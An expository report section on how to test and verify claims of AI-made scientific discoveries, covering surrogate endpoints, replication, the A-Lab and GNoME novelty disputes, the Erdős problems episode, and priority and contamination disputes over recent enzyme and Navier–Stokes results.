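Besides tests with hidden answers, Wang and colleagues propose "discovery challenges", for which no authoritative answer exists when the evaluation begins. The first is the Parkinson's disease challenge described earlier. A partner has tested genes across the whole genome in neurons that model the disease, to find which help the cells survive and which harm them. The AI system receives these results and must rank existing compounds by how likely they are to protect the neurons. For the highest-ranked compounds whose mechanism is unknown, it must also propose one.

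The system commits to every claim before anyone reveals the sealed material, which includes a control set and part of the partner's ranking. It must support each proposed mechanism with a real source and describe that source accurately. It can also state that the evidence is too weak for a prediction, and the scoring accounts for this because the system would otherwise have an incentive to guess.

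Only part of this test is fully prospective. The sealed ranking already exists, and a system could match much of it from published pharmacology, because it puts known protective compounds near the top and known poisons near the bottom. The stronger test will put the leading candidates into an assay that measures the survival of individual cells, and nobody knows those results yet.

The proposal sends only the top candidates to that assay, so it would have the same limits as any test of top-ranked molecules. Adding randomly chosen compounds and some that the system ranked low would show whether the system's ranking is informative. The same assay should also include the partner's top choices, since a system that only matches the preliminary ranking has added little.

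### From the dish to the patient

A drug that protects neurons in a dish may not help a person with Parkinson's disease. Testers use early measures such as neuron survival because the outcome they care about can take years to appear. In medicine, such a measure is called a surrogate endpoint. Unlike the outputs of the simulators and predictors discussed earlier, it is a real measurement, but a treatment can improve it without helping patients.

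An antibacterial can fail in patients for simple quantitative reasons. Proteins in the blood bind many drugs, and usually only the unbound part can act on bacteria. Suppose a molecule must reach 32 micrograms per millilitre to work in a dish without these proteins, and 95% of it binds to them in the blood. The total concentration in the blood would then have to be 32/0.05 = 640 micrograms per millilitre, which may well be toxic. The liver may also break the molecule down within minutes. Neither problem would show up in the first assay, but a laboratory can test for both before anyone takes the drug.

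Other failures appear only in patients. After a heart attack, people with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose heartbeats had improved on the drugs, so the drugs seemed to be working. But 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

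An early measure can therefore be strongly correlated with the outcome and still mislead. It is reliable only if a treatment that changes the measure also changes the outcome by the expected amount, including through any side effects. The best evidence for this comes from earlier trials of similar treatments that recorded both the measure and the outcome. Such trials may not exist for a new kind of drug, which is a problem for systems built to find new kinds of drug.

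Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis that Insilico Medicine developed with AI, has got further than most AI-designed drugs. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. Both groups were small, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and lung capacity is an early measure, so a longer and larger trial would be needed to find out whether the drug helps patients live longer.

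## Establishing that a result is real, new and the system's own

A claim of AI discovery can fail even after a positive laboratory result, because the result is wrong, already known or not the system's own work. Several well-known claims were challenged on one of these points.

### What a repeat can rule out

Scientists can repeat more or less of an experiment, and how much they repeat determines which mistakes they can find.

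| What someone repeats | Mistakes it can expose | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis of the same data | Software faults, poor interpretation | A bad measurement or sample |
| The measurement, by a different method | Faults of the first method | A contaminated or mislabelled sample |
| The whole experiment, with a fresh sample | Contamination, a bad batch | Habits peculiar to the laboratory |
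| The whole experiment, in another laboratory | Local habits, equipment and suppliers | A flaw in the shared instructions |

The plan for the invented antibacterial search requires activity in two separate assays. Suppose both use a dye that glows when bacteria are alive, and 18 molecules pass the first. Four of them stop the dye from glowing without harming the bacteria, so they will pass the second assay too. If the second assay instead counted the colonies that grow after treatment, it would reject all four.

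### The materials from A-Lab

A-Lab's robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. A crystal scatters them strongly only at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. Software adjusts a model of the intended crystal until the model's calculated pattern fits the measured one. The software then determines whether the synthesis worked and changes the recipe if it didn't.

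The laboratory's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that it had made 41 new materials from 58 predicted ones in 17 days. Human help raised the total to 43. A group of chemists, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 and concluded that none was new. Seven were only partial successes, because the intended compound made up less than half of the product. Of the other 36, all but one had at least one of these problems:

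| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure fitted to the data isn't the predicted one | 8 |
| A disordered version is already known, and nothing shows that the product is ordered | 24 |
| A database already lists the compound | 3 |

The most common problem is telling whether different atoms in a crystal have fixed places or share the same places at random. One of A-Lab's products was Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. In the predicted structure, each nickel atom has a fixed place among the magnesium atoms. But chemists have long known that the two metals can also occupy the same places at random, and the two versions have almost the same X-ray pattern.

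A small peak distinguishes them. In the ordered crystal, layers that contain both metals alternate with layers that contain only magnesium, so the arrangement repeats every 4.203 ångströms. Layers a distance d apart scatter X-rays of wavelength λ strongly at an angle θ if

λ = 2d sin θ.

With the usual wavelength of 1.541 ångströms, θ is 10.6°. Instruments report twice this angle, so the peak should appear at 21.1°. In the random version, all the layers are alike on average, so waves from neighbouring layers cancel at this angle. A-Lab's pattern has no peak there.

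The spacing also fits a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and a mixture's spacing should fall between them in proportion to its nickel content. A spacing of 4.203 implies that (4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172), or about 26%, of the metal atoms are nickel, which is close to the 25% in the recipe.

Leeman and colleagues suspect that such errors arise because disorder is expensive to model. Calculations usually give every atom a fixed place and compare energies at absolute zero, which ignores an advantage that random mixing has in a hot furnace. If two elements share a set of positions equally, mixing lowers the free energy by up to kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is

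8.617 × 10⁻⁵ × 1,273 × 0.693 = 0.076 electronvolts.

An ordered crystal can therefore be the stable form in the calculation but not in the furnace if its energy is lower by less than this amount.

The developers (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in *Author Correction*, defending most of the identifications but not the novelty. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive. Reviewers checked this work. (These aren't the same 36 as in the table, which leaves out partial successes.) The developers explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title now has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They removed the four inconclusive compounds from the count of successes, along with another that was in the training data by mistake. If that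 last compound is also removed from the list of targets, the success rate falls from 71% (41/58) to 63% (36/57).

The disagreement over what A-Lab made is unresolved because both sides were reinterpreting the same measurements. Leeman and colleagues had to recover the data from published graphs and don't claim that their own fits are definitive. Reanalysis can't settle every case. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 electrons while an antimony atom has 51, so the X-ray pattern barely changes when the two swap places. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei instead and could distinguish some pairs of elements that X-rays can't.

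### How many of GNoME's crystals are new or useful

A similar dispute concerns GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new stable crystals in 2023. "Stable" here means that the crystal's calculated energy is lower than that of any mixture of known compounds with the same overall composition. Google DeepMind counted about 381,000 as stable after also comparing the predicted crystals with one another.

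Google DeepMind reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's 381,000 predicted structures, about 0.2%. *From prediction to realization* describes the same gap across the field, where millions of structures have been predicted but only several hundred made. The 736 are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but weaker evidence about the rest of its predictions, because chemists chose them for their own reasons and probably favoured compounds that were easy to make.

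Leeman and colleagues looked at a small fraction of GNoME's database and noticed that, as with A-Lab's targets, ordered versions of known disordered compounds were counted as new. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri argued in 2024 that there was little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. They noted that thousands of GNoME's compounds contain scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, and that few people could use these compounds even if they exist. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of structures that laboratories had made.

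Specialists could narrow the disagreement without new experiments by examining a random sample of the 381,000 predictions. If they classed 120 out of 200 as minor variants of known compounds, the share in the whole database would plausibly be between 53% and 67%. They would first have to agree on what counts as a minor variant. Leeman and colleagues ask anyone who claims a new material to explain how it differs from the known ones.

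### Searching under other names

A-Lab's developers checked for novelty by choosing targets that the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystals, marked as "theoretical". This label meant that the main catalogue of known crystals didn't contain them. But the Materials Project has no disordered compounds, and the catalogue lacks many compounds that chemists know, so the label was weak evidence that a compound was new.

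The same compound can also be written with two formulas. A-Lab reported making Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃. Halving every number gives SnSbPb₂O₆.₅, which was already in the catalogue in disordered form. Another product, KMn₃O₆, becomes K₀.₃₃MnO₂ when divided by three, and a very similar compound, K₀.₃MnO₂, was already in the literature. A text search for either of A-Lab's formulas would miss the earlier entry, so the search has to use the ratio of the elements and the arrangement of the atoms.

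In other fields, the searcher needs to check patents, theses and work in other languages, and needs a specialist who knows the older names for the finding. The tester should repeat the search just before any announcement, because the finding may have been published since the first search. Three of A-Lab's compounds, for example, entered the literature after GNoME's developers had copied the catalogue but before the A-Lab paper appeared.

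Leeman and colleagues add that laboratories should test whether known materials could explain the data before concluding that a new one has formed. If someone heats elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ, the checks should include XY, XZ, YZ, other combinations of all three and any unreacted ingredients. A program that only checks how well XYZ fits the pattern will tend to identify XYZ even when it hasn't formed.

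### What "open" meant on the Erdős site

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published, and Bloom's site called a problem "open" if he personally didn't know of a paper that solved it. Weil deleted the post.

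The search was useful, but Weil's claim was wrong because it assumed that Bloom knew of every published solution. Bloom had never claimed to have searched the whole literature for solutions to hundreds of problems, many of them obscure.

Even a few problems with overlooked solutions can account for most of a system's apparent successes on a list of open problems. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 problems marked "open" already have published solutions, and that these are the easier ones. A system answers 60% of them, by finding the paper or by proving the result again, but only 1% of the 950 that are open. It reports about 40 successes, of which 30, or about three-quarters, were already published. An answer to a supposedly open problem is therefore a reason to search the literature again, especially if the proof is short.

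### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembles the one that led scientists to CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, but nobody has established what the new system does.

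Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. They had not yet published. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He says the group used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its AI found for itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude, and worries that Anthropic trained later models on them.

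The journalist Zimmer reports Anthropic's reply in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* The company said it knew of no earlier published work on the system. It also said that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Much of both accounts can be true. Mestre's work was unpublished, so Anthropic could have been the first to announce the system even if the Copenhagen group had found it first. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the repeats beside it. Mestre says his group had recognised those too. He raises the possibility that his drafts were used, but no public evidence shows that they were.

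If Claude had no access to the drafts, Mestre's work strengthens part of Anthropic's case, because two groups would have independently found the same pattern and Claude would have passed an unplanned rediscovery test whose answer was not in the literature. If Claude had seen the drafts, the result would be much weaker evidence of its ability. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen group noticed the repeats. It could also ask the current model, without access to the databases, what lies beside such enzymes in these viruses. A detailed correct answer would suggest contamination.

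To test whether the agents' reasoning was needed, a reasonable baseline is to run software for finding repeated DNA, which has existed for years, on the DNA around all 3,500 enzymes and see whether the same system ranks near the top. Human help also matters. Zimmer reports that the scientists supplied five example enzymes and did not describe their exact prompts. The choice of examples could have steered the search, even unintentionally.

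### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026, 12 hours after a related announcement by two mathematicians, Quanta Magazine reported. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated with him privately, had shown that the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's solution also uses an external force.

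According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work began on 1 September, after the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They ran a new internal model on all the open problems. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. A and B ask for a proof that the flow stays smooth, while C and D ask for a counterexample and allow an external force. OpenAI suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others.

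The agents first solved a version of the Euler problem without a force. Staff then moved agents over from the other problems, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the millions of dollars.

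Buckmaster gives a different account in a public statement. He and Alpöge had obtained their Euler result on 15 August and checked it in Lean a week later, and had put all their drafts into Codex. He says OpenAI first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement, and that he learned only later in the conversation that a whole team had been working on it. The use of an external force alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else pursuing that route. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions and got no answer. But he also wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

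They also disagree about what happened next. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports Buckmaster's allegation that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, wanted Alpöge removed from the list of authors.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Clubic notes that, by default, OpenAI trains on data from individual accounts, whose users can opt out, but not on data from business accounts. The pair's account type and settings could therefore help establish whether their data was used.

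The external force is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. Versions C and D have been public since 2000, and OpenAI says it tried all four versions. The method was also public. Scientific American credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with developing the approach that the AI used, and Buckmaster says his work's central idea came from them. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have learned the approach from published papers. OpenAI also points out that its Euler result, unlike the pair's, involves no force. The Codex sessions could still have helped, because a model can benefit from a general strategy without reproducing a proof.

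By OpenAI's account, the system also had other outside help. The rumour was wrong in its details, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes, but it gave OpenAI a reason to spend a great deal on problems that might otherwise have seemed hopeless. Staff also decided which problem looked most promising and when to share ideas between groups. The model may have done all the mathematics, but a test report should list these decisions as human contributions.

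### Records that would settle the disputes

Most of the disputed facts leave traces that somebody could check:

| Record | Question about the enzymes | Question about Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt and example, with times | Did anyone mention repeats or these viruses? | When did a prompt first mention an external force? |
| The training data | Did they include Mestre's drafts? | Did they include text from the Codex sessions? |
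| Account types and privacy settings | Did they permit training on his uploads? | Did they permit training on the sessions? |
| Pages and files that the agents opened | How did the agents reach the 2022 data? | Did they read the earlier papers on forcing? |
| The other group's dated drafts | When did the group notice the repeats? | What did the pair have before 1 September? |

OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, which would help with the first row. A complete log is better than a selection because the important prompt may be an early one that a team has forgotten or thinks trivial. The log should also record what staff knew when they wrote each prompt, including rumours.

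Researchers can preserve evidence for their side of a dispute without publishing early. If Mestre's group had deposited a cryptographic hash of each draft with an outside party, it could now prove that each draft existed by the date of its deposit. A copy of the account settings saved on the same day would show whether the company had permission to train on the upload.

The training data are the hardest record to check, because a company can't publish its users' private text. An independent auditor could search the data for distinctive formulas, gene sequences or phrases from the drafts, which would still be there after names were removed. A match would show that the material was in the data, but not that it helped the system. The search could miss a summary or paraphrase, so finding no match would be weaker evidence that the idea was absent.

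A more direct test is to train a version of the model without any user data and run the search again with the same prompts. Success would show that the user data weren't necessary, while failure would be ambiguous unless several runs with the original model had succeeded. Each repeat of the Navier–Stokes effort could cost millions of dollars. The enzyme search took 21 hours, so starting there would probably be much cheaper.
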